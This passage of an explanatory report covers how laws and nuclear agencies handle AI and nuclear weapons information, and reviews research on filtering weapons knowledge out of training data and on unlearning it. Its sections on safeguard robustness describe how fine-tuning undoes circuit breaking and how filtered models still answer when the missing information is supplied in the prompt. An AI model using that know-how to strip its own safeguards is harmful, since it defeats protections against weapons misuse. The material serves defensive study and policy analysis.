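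The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explains in more detail how to comply with the Act. It is part of a voluntary code of practice, and independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while others must show this another way.

The chapter requires every signatory to consider CBRN risks, including the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for someone who wants to make or use a weapon, or significantly increases the damage they could do. The company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. Filtering training data is one of the safeguards the chapter suggests, alongside monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and releasing it in stages.

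METR (2025), an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example company framework modelled on the chapter. The framework has four main categories of risk: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company analyses the danger and decides whether it is acceptable. Two companies could get the same test results for nuclear weapons and reach different conclusions if one compared its model with a search engine and the other with an expert tutor.

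Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before release. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

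SB 53 covers nuclear weapons through its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. A company must explain how it assesses and reduces that risk. It can choose its own method, such as filtering data or filtering answers, but it can be penalised for failing to carry out the plan it publishes.

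SB 53 also does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information in a model's answer that is already publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. Under federal nuclear secrecy law, by contrast, a leaked document can remain classified however many people have read it. A model that recited such a document word for word might therefore reveal Restricted Data without creating a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

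The exception is narrower for compilations. It would probably not apply if a model combined fifty public facts into a working design that nobody had published, because the design would not be available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. SB 53 therefore applies more easily to the kind of case that worried the government in *Progressive* than to ordinary copying. Deciding how similar two technical accounts must be would be hard, and might require an expert with a security clearance.

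New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The governor negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final version mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

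The thresholds in all these laws fit some nuclear risks better than others. A model that can work out a weapon design from general physics will probably be large and expensive. But a small model could reproduce a leaked document if the document appeared often enough in its training data. That model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds, as would most models that a nuclear utility fine-tuned on its own security plans.

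### Federal testing and the White House accord

The most specific federal instruction on AI and nuclear weapons was directed at the Department of Energy. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 120 days to start building a way to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to act mainly through the NNSA and prepare classified and unclassified tests, including some that used Restricted Data. The plan called for automated tests and questioning by human experts, and the NNSA was to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

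Under this arrangement, the NNSA can check an alarming answer about weapon design against actual designs, whereas the European and state laws leave companies to assess such answers themselves. But the memorandum did not compel any company to submit a model.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and told officials to review actions taken under it. His order did not expressly cancel the memorandum, so the instruction to the NNSA survived but lost much of its political backing. The administration continued to support testing in general. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with developers and other agencies to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including nuclear ones. The NNSA's work with Anthropic, which produced a classifier for nuclear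 conversations, also continued into 2025. All of this work depends on companies agreeing to take part.

Six technology companies made further voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026 in a White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). It adds outside scrutiny of how a company manages its risks, which the 2024 memorandum did not provide. The benefit for nuclear information may be small unless the auditors have security clearances, because an uncleared auditor could confirm that a company runs the filter it claims to run, but not whether the filter catches the right information.

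### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is bound | Stage controlled | How "sensitive" is defined | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Nobody; guidance for developers, providers and users | Training data, service limits and end use | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles are examples; no definition | No dedicated checker | None |
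| China's two data and services standards | AI service providers; recommended, but used in registration | Data sources, training data and outputs | 29 content risks for data and 31 for outputs; none names nuclear weapons | Providers, outside assessors and regulators | None in the standards; possible trouble with registration |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Risk assessment, safeguards and documentation | By outcome: CBRN risk, including lower barriers to weapons | Developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
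| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure, risk assessment and incident reports | By outcome: expert-level CBRN help that could cause mass harm, except through public information | Developers; state officials receive reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reports | By outcome, much as in California | Developers and a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
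| US memorandum of October 2024 | Federal agencies | Testing of finished models | Nuclear and radiological risk, judged partly against classified information | NNSA | None for developers |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Company management | No separate definition reported | External auditors and board committees | None |

### Why most rules leave the filter to developers

A regulator that published a list of nuclear documents for developers to remove would break the rule against confirming secrets in the open literature. The list would also show a foreign weapons programme which documents to look for. Supplying digital fingerprints instead of titles would not solve the problem, because a developer would learn that a document was sensitive as soon as its fingerprint matched.

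Naming only the banned subjects reveals less than listing the sensitive details, but a ban on a whole subject such as uranium enrichment would remove a great deal of harmless writing. Narrowing the ban to the sensitive details would require describing them, which would reveal more.

A rule about outcomes can prohibit models from helping someone build a nuclear weapon, and lawmakers can write it without describing how to build one. Developers can choose safeguards that suit their products. A company with a closed model may prefer to screen conversations, while a company that publishes its weights may need to filter the training data. Lawmakers also do not need to rewrite the rule each time safeguards improve.

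The European and Californian rules require developers to assess risk. This approach works less well for nuclear weapons than for most other dangers, because private companies cannot easily measure the outcome and may lack the knowledge and legal authority to assess the risk properly. A company could at least comply with a requirement to filter certain data.

Timing is another argument for rules on training data. Developers usually test a model's abilities during or after training, when removing a subject may require expensive retraining. A company that finds a problem a month before release has a strong incentive to add an output filter instead. A filter may be adequate for a closed model, but not if the company later publishes the weights.

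Supporters of rules that name the data can also argue that compliance is easier to check, because inspectors can examine a dataset and the filter's records, whereas deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" takes judgement. The Chinese standards take this approach, and their percentages are easy to audit, but a developer could meet every one of them and still train on weapons information.

An official list of documents to remove from training data would be a poor substitute for testing the model. Removing documents doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the ability in question, because it may infer what it never read or look it up. A developer that had removed everything on the list might also reasonably think it had done its duty and test the finished model less carefully.

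A more promising rule would require large developers to tell a regulator whether they filter training data for nuclear weapons information, how they tested the filter, and how much harmless material it removed. The EU's documentation requirement already partly does this. Developers could keep their search terms confidential, and regulators could compare companies without publishing details that would help people find the secrets.

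The companies would still need help deciding what to look for. The NNSA has given Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs for conversations, and in principle it could write one for documents. That would be harder, because a user's intent is often clear from a conversation, but the text of a neutron physics paper doesn't show whether someone wants it for designing a reactor or a weapon.

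## How do nuclear agencies use AI without exposing protected information?

Nuclear agencies protect their information mainly by controlling which documents staff can put into which AI tools. Sorting documents is easier for them than for AI companies because most of their sensitive documents are already marked. The tools they have described publicly also process documents without being trained on them. That may be changing, since the NNSA has asked companies for ideas on developing AI with classified data, and the Pentagon has reportedly discussed letting companies train models on military secrets. A model doesn't keep the markings from the documents it is trained on, so the agencies would lose much of the control they have now.

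### What Energy Department staff may enter

The main policy is the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Energy Secretary approved in December 2025 and the department amended in January 2026. Under this policy, restrictions on data apply whether the data is in a training set, a prompt or an output.

Staff must check what data each tool is approved for. If a tool is approved only for open data, an employee can't paste in a company's proprietary reactor design, someone's personal details or controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is the government's general label for unclassified material that the law protects. The rule covers prompts "whether independent or aggregated", so staff must also consider what a series of individually harmless prompts could reveal together.

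An employee who is unsure whether something is classified must ask a person trained in classification before using the tool. If no such person is available, the policy directs the employee to the chief AI officer or the chief information security officer. Those officials may know a lot about software, but they have no particular ability to judge whether a paragraph of weapons physics is classified.

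Security officials at each site or laboratory approve AI tools, largely through the process they use for other government software. If a laboratory builds its own model or downloads an open-weight one, the standard federal review of cloud products may not apply, so an official must approve an equally rigorous assessment. Since April 2026, the chief AI officer has also had to approve uses that meet the White House budget office's definition of "high-impact."

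Users are responsible for checking a tool's output. They must verify facts, look for invented statements and decide whether the output suits its purpose, taking more care when the stakes are higher. These checks are mostly about accuracy. A tool may also produce controlled information, and under the policy staff must then follow the usual procedures for a spill, the term for protected information turning up where it shouldn't. But the policy doesn't require a classifier to review every output, so the user has to notice the spill first, which is hard when the pieces of information are sensitive only in combination.

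The policy does not apply to basic or applied research, or to AI that forms part of a national security system. The department's instructions specific to generative AI therefore leave out many of the places where staff handle weapons data, though older rules on classified information and cybersecurity still cover the exempt work.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, issued a broader rule in March 2026. ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the right accreditation.

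ISOO also distinguishes three types of system: those that learn from their users, those that stay as their developers left them, and those that take in outside information, such as web pages, but do not pass on or learn from what users enter. ISOO notes that the third type is common in regulated work because it protects users' data better, but the ban on internet-connected systems appears to cover it. That seems sensible, since an assistant that searches the web to answer a secret question may reveal part of the question in its search terms.

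ISOO's notice implements the executive orders on ordinary classified information and CUI. It does not mention Restricted Data, which has its own statute, or explain how agencies should classify a model's weights.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's tools

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published less about what its staff may enter into AI tools. In a September 2024 compliance plan, the NRC said it had written "AI Rules of Behavior", with a training course, and had set up a governance board that could forbid particular tools. Those rules do not appear to be public. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* commits the agency to encryption, access controls and monitoring for its AI systems but does not mention Safeguards Information. Because Safeguards Information is unclassified but legally protected, ISOO's ban presumably covers it, though an explicit NRC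 instruction would be clearer.

The NRC's public list of AI uses, *How We Are Using SI*, has four entries. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that an executive order of September 2026 led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Staff use Microsoft's Copilot and an internal chatbot called SimplifAI. The agency is also preparing to use ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for work that includes summarising and organising non-sensitive information. The list leaves out classified, sensitive and research uses, so it cannot show whether the agency uses AI on protected material.

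SimplifAI began operating in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model but draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The agency's chief data officer told FedScoop that most of its AI projects were still pilots, and said its tests of OpenAI and Google models used only public data.

### Which records can a licensing assistant use?

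When the owner of a nuclear power station asks to raise a reactor's maximum output (a power uprate), NRC staff have to review about 120 technical areas. The work involves 17 branches of the agency, and staff aim to finish in under a year. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes two versions of SimplifAI that help them. Each has built-in instructions, selected documents and a set of tested prompts. A project manager can ask for a one-page summary of the application. A technical reviewer can compare it with earlier approvals, or check whether it answers questions that the NRC put to previous applicants.

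Most of the relevant documents are in ADAMS, the NRC's electronic records system. The agency wrote the rules for what ADAMS contains without AI in mind. Under guidance from the NRC (2024), staff normally publish licensing records after removing any sensitive material. The NRC's safety evaluation of an earlier uprate would usually be public, so either the agency or a private company could use it in an AI assistant.

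The application might also contain a fuel supplier's proprietary calculations. The NRC can keep these in the non-public part of ADAMS as "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information". This label covers information whose loss or misuse could foreseeably harm the public interest, a company's finances or someone's privacy, among other things. An internal assistant could read the calculations if its approval covered that kind of data, but a trial limited to public records could not use them. The non-public part of ADAMS can also hold export-controlled information. If the NRC gave this information to an outside developer with foreign engineers, the transfer might count as an export.

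If the uprate also required new guard patrols, the documents describing them would probably be Safeguards Information. Under NRC guidance, staff may not put Safeguards Information or classified information into ADAMS. An assistant that draws only on ADAMS therefore can't retrieve the patrol schedule unless someone has filed it there by mistake. A person would have to review that part of the application separately.

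This arrangement protects individual documents well but protects less against compilation, because staff review records for release one at a time. Restricting SimplifAI would not solve this problem. The NRC launched a public, AI-powered search of ADAMS in January 2025, and anyone can download public records and give them to another model.

The main argument for these assistants is that they save time. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes an Energy Department project that analysed more than 1,200 documents on advanced reactors and found that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that blocked progress. The project team proposes using AI agents for these routine exchanges, and claims that this could cut the cost of licensing from $500 million to $28 million and the time from seven years to 15 months. The 95% figure is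 easier to believe than the projected fall in cost because it comes from real documents.

In another trial, a tool called Gordian turned reactor documents into parts of an NRC application. The Department of Energy says Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, a department spokesperson acknowledged that Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. Confusing the two could be serious if reviewers missed the mistake.

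### A cloud for nuclear weapons data

The NNSA wants to use AI for work that involves Restricted Data, which the NRC keeps out of ADAMS. In June 2026, the NNSA announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the Secret level. NNSA (2026) says the environment will connect its laboratories, plants and other sites so they can share tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis, while keeping the existing boundaries between sites.

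The NNSA says one of its clouds is the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret Restricted Data, which seems to mean permission to use one environment across the whole organisation. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that the agency already had a classified cloud on its national security network, a Microsoft cloud for secret information put there by a team at Sandia, one of the NNSA's laboratories.

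The new cloud will also support the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A week after the launch, the NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for ideas. NNSA (2025) lists classified AI development and preparing training data among the agency's main interests. The agency hopes to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", and its aims include speeding up nuclear weapons development and improving nonproliferation work.

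The NNSA's request for information suggests that the agency is considering training models in the new classified cloud. However, the request does not commit the agency to buy anything, and the NNSA has not announced that it will train models on Restricted Data there. Staff could also use the cloud without any training, for example by running a finished commercial model and letting it read secret documents.

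The Pentagon reportedly plans to let AI companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. An unnamed defence official described the plan to *MIT Technology Review*, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, officials would test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the results would be separate models for military use, so the public versions would not be trained on the classified data. Both articles rely on the same original report, and neither describes training on nuclear weapons data.

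### Reading a secret and learning it

Retrieving a secret document does not add it to the model's weights. If the system deletes the conversation, the document remains only in the library it came from, where the agency can restrict or remove it.

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who works on Iraq. When the analyst asks a question, the system searches a library that contains only documents the analyst is allowed to see. A commercial model on secure servers then writes the answer. The analyst can't get a secret report about China this way, because the report isn't in the library and the model never trained on it.

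Training on the report would be riskier. German warns that the right prompts could extract any confidential file that a model saw in training. This probably overstates how much models memorise, but an agency couldn't easily predict which passages a model would repeat, and testing could miss some. A paraphrase could also do as much damage as the original wording if it gave, for example, the correct dimensions of a weapon component.

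Mistakes are also harder to correct once a model has trained on a document. If an administrator finds a misfiled document in a library that the model only searches, they can delete it and the model won't retrieve it again. Deleting a document after training doesn't change the model's weights, so the agency might need to go back to a version from before the mistake and repeat the training without that document.

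No public rule specifies how to classify a model's weights after training on classified information. The Department of Energy's policy comes closest. It requires people who train a model to follow the markings on the training data, and it requires controls on access to the model that match the data's sensitivity. A model trained on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) should therefore be available only to people who may see UCNI. But the policy excludes national security systems, where training on Restricted Data would probably take place.

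The safest approach would be to give a model's weights the highest classification of anything in the training data, and to treat every answer as equally secret until a trained person had reviewed it. But adding one Secret report to a million unclassified papers would then make the whole model Secret. A reviewer can black out the sensitive lines in a document and release the rest, but nobody knows how to do that reliably with weights.

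Even a suitable clearance would not be enough to determine who could use the model, because agencies also limit secrets to people who need them for their work. Two employees with the same clearance may have access to different documents, and a model trained on both sets might give either employee information meant for the other. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for government AI systems, told German that in this situation "compartmentalization goes out the window."

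An agency could train separate models, but the number rises quickly. Suppose it has ten restricted subjects and an employee may have access to any combination of them. There are 1,023 possible combinations, apart from having no access, and each would need its own model if everyone were to get the full benefit of the information they could see and nothing more. A retrieval system needs only one model and a permission check on each document. (Retrieval doesn't prevent compilation, since an employee might be entitled to see two documents separately while the conclusion drawn from them is more secret than either.)

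### Should private AI companies have nuclear data?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and opposes giving AI models sensitive nuclear information. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that doing so creates a new risk of spreading nuclear weapons, because commercial models and the software they depend on are not secure enough. Weak access controls could let a country or group gain know-how it lacked. The paper adds that giving models this information could make it harder for governments to keep their international promises to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes.

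Khlaaf has also called Anthropic's nuclear safeguards "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter serves little purpose if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument somewhat understates what a model might infer from public sources, but it supports her objection to training on secrets, which would give a model the information it now lacks. The NNSA's work with Anthropic did not require such training, because the agency supplied example prompts instead of classified information.

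Guerra and Khlaaf also object to using AI in licensing because, they say, sensitive data would have to go into the models. The power uprate example suggests this is only partly true. An assistant can do useful work with public records, and the NRC keeps the most dangerous documents out of ADAMS. The argument is stronger when an assistant needs proprietary designs for enrichment or reprocessing plants.

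Their other objection to AI in licensing is unrelated to secrecy. They argue that writing a safety case makes engineers understand why a plant is safe, and that engineers may lose this understanding if a machine writes the document. Gordian's trouble with safety limits gives that concern some support. The NRC answers that SimplifAI assists reviewers, who still make the judgements, and that it preserves knowledge the agency would otherwise lose when experienced staff leave.

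The NNSA argues for working with private companies because they move faster than the government. Its head, Brandon Williams, told an Amazon conference that the government "can no longer set the pace", because companies spend far more on AI than it does. He says in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that an agency that takes five to seven years to buy technology will end up with something obsolete, and that cloud services let it keep up. Contractors already run the NNSA's laboratories and weapons plants under strict security rules. AI companies could work under similar rules, though few have much experience of doing so.

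Williams' argument supports retrieval more strongly than training. An agency that keeps its secrets in a document library can switch to a better model whenever one appears, whereas an agency that trains a model on Restricted Data has to repeat the training to keep up. Training may still be necessary for some of what the NNSA wants, because a model that has learned only public physics might not understand a secret weapons report well enough to be useful, and a document library would not fully make up for that.

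## Can weapons knowledge be kept out of a model's training?

Developers can keep much weapons knowledge out of a model's training, at least in small models. Filtering the training data makes a model markedly worse at answering questions about the filtered subject, and the effect survives later retraining better than most safeguards added to a finished model. But filters miss some documents and remove a lot of harmless text, and a model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. The experiments so far have mostly concerned biology and medicine, so they give only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons.

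### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment, by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on a filtered version of it, and compared the models' knowledge of biological threats.

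The team took its labelled examples of what to remove from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a collection of papers and multiple-choice questions that other researchers published in 2024. WMDP covers knowledge that is close to dangerous subjects but fairly harmless in itself. One question is about why historians and microbiologists struggle to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. The biology collection contains 24,453 papers on sensitive subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

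The filter starts with a blocklist. The team had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, pick out scientific terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers and then check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. Software then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.

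A classifier can then review the documents that the blocklist catches. The team trained ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text, on 198,184 labelled documents. Because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, the team also had a model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles, and added ordinary web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier scores each section of a document from 0 to 1, and one section above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document. The team set the threshold very low, at 0.0105.

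They tried several combinations of the two steps. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. This discarded 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million. Another version added the classifier in the final stage, when the models learned from a smaller set of better-quality text. That version removed 4.96% of the documents in the final stage, compared with 9.36% for the blocklist alone. A version that used the classifier throughout, with the threshold at 0.5, removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage.

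Building both filtering steps and applying them throughout took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The blocklist sorted most documents with simple text searches, so only about one in twelve went to the classifier, which takes more computing to run.

### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). O'Brien and colleagues then needed a fair way to test the models, because the WMDP questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question.

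The team discarded those 405 questions. They also ran a second test that never showed the model the four answers together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own and counted the most probable one as its choice. The general tests covered academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

| Filter | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers shown separately | Academic subjects | Average of four general tests |
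|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the answers appeared separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 percentage points, while the model trained with the best filter beat it by 9. The team suspected that filtered models might be unfamiliar with exam questions, so they gave two of the models extra practice on other subjects. Both improved by about two points and the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model knew less.

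General ability hardly changed. The blocklist alone lowered scores by about half a point on average, and adding the classifier seemed to help, though most of that gain came from one reading test. The team acknowledges that standard tests could still miss damage in specialised fields.

The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. The team stopped training once it could answer half of the original WMDP questions, and says its models are weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. Removing knowledge from such a model is probably easier than removing it from one of the best models now on sale.

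### The documents a filter misses

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches. Suppose a training collection contains 10,000 hazardous documents and a filter has 95% recall. The filter leaves 500 of them for the model to learn from. At 98% recall, which the Deep Ignorance blocklist achieved on test documents, it would leave 200. No realistic filter could fully satisfy the Chinese framework's clause on weapons data.

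Whether 500 missed documents matter depends on what they contain. They might all be news articles that mention a weapon in passing, or they might include one account detailed enough to make the others unnecessary. They are also unlikely to be a random sample. A filter built mainly from scientific papers will work best on similar writing, so the documents it misses may be forum posts, translations or plain-language explanations. The 98% figure comes from test documents much like the ones used to build the filter, so recall on the whole internet could be lower.

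Documents that a filter misses matter more with larger models, which typically need fewer examples to learn something. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed the effect of misses with a deliberately simple task: keeping Spanish out of a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering worked when it caught every Spanish story, but the model's Spanish improved quickly once a few slipped through.

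A developer can catch more sensitive documents by removing more text, but this also removes more harmless documents. In the Deep Ignorance test that included web pages, only 44% of the documents the blocklist flagged were sensitive. About a third of the documents in that test were sensitive, far more than on the internet, so the share of harmless documents among the 34.5 million discarded was probably much higher. The blocklist included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. Two such terms in a page about vaccination or birth defects could be enough to remove it.

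### Retraining a filtered model

Safeguards for an open-weight model need tamper resistance, the ability to survive further training by whoever downloads it. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have little of it, and several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can usually undo them. (A step is one adjustment of the model's weights.)

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the sensitive WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking had done slightly better than filtering on the original multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning.

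Circuit breaking also failed without a deliberate attack. When the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered models' knowledge of those threats did not increase. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

Even so, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not a high barrier. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the team accepts that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text may be harder to obtain, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create. But that cost is an obstacle only until someone else assembles a suitable collection and shares it.

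Filtering gives no protection when the missing information is in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 biology questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about text on a subject they had not been trained on. Circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using such text, and combining it with filtering gave the widest protection. None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the missing information.

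This weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could let the model search a library of sensitive research only when it is answering trusted users.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without any particular knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents. If they are right, weapon designs are a better target for filtering than hate speech. The team also trained a model on false information about biological threats, expecting this to strengthen the filter, but it did not clearly help and often raised the model's score on the threat questions.

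### What AI companies have disclosed

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered all four CBRN subjects. The researchers tried six ways of recognising harmful documents, from a list of names to a large model with written instructions. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by asking a model harmful and harmless questions.

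The large model with instructions did best on these artificial documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines recall and precision. A much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the team had the small classifier scan everything and tried using the large one as a second check. The model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on CBRN questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team thinks this may be because real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. A developer that tests its filter only on examples written by another model could easily overestimate the filter in the same way.

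The small classifier worked better alone. In a pair of medium-sized models, filtering modestly reduced accuracy on WMDP questions, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of science, mathematics, code or general writing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, leaving that to future work.

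OpenAI has said less about its method. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company's description of an open-weight model it released that year. OpenAI wrote that it had reused CBRN filters to screen the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that large AI companies have the money for this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" because they fear helping competitors and attracting copyright claims.

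O'Brien and colleagues looked at what several leading developers had published about filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, O'Brien adds that he has seen little about filtering from developers of open-source models.

Some developers filter training data for reasons other than removing weapons information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicate documents, sexual content and sensitive personal information from a model's pretraining data. The developer says future filters will look for specific harms. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filters its data for safety without having looked for weapons information.

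### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because one paragraph is sensitive wastes a lot of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual words instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while preserving related subjects, especially biology.

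To label individual words, they first used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as "references to health and medical information". They marked a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to neighbouring words to cover whole phrases. They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to process a full training collection.

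The classifier allowed two kinds of filtering. The first kept the medical words in the text as context but did not train the model to predict them. The second replaced each medical word with a blank marker. This removed more medical knowledge but left gaps in the sentences.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured how well each model predicted medical text, then calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well. For the largest model, replacing words made learning to predict medical text more than 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for filtering whole documents. Both methods worked better on larger models.

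The models trained on text with words replaced scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and no worse in other subjects. When asked open questions about health, one wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A fluent wrong answer could hinder someone planning harm, but it could also hurt an ordinary user who believed it.

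Refusal training may help with that problem, though some researchers had worried that a model can't learn to decline questions on a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to filtered and unfiltered models. The model with words removed from its training data declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and still answered other questions normally. The model with whole documents removed did worse, refusing unrelated questions almost as often as medical ones.

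Classifier mistakes still weakened the filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, the first few errors caused much of the decline. Developers can compensate by removing more text, since a large model may still learn harmless subjects from what is left, but more aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything. Rathi and Radford also warn that although filtering worked better in larger models, this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

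### Removing knowledge after training

A developer that didn't filter its data can still try unlearning, which costs much less than training a new model. The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). A model converts each word it processes into a long list of numbers that later parts of the model use. RMU fine-tunes the model so that these numbers become meaningless for text on the unwanted subject but stay close to their original values for other text.

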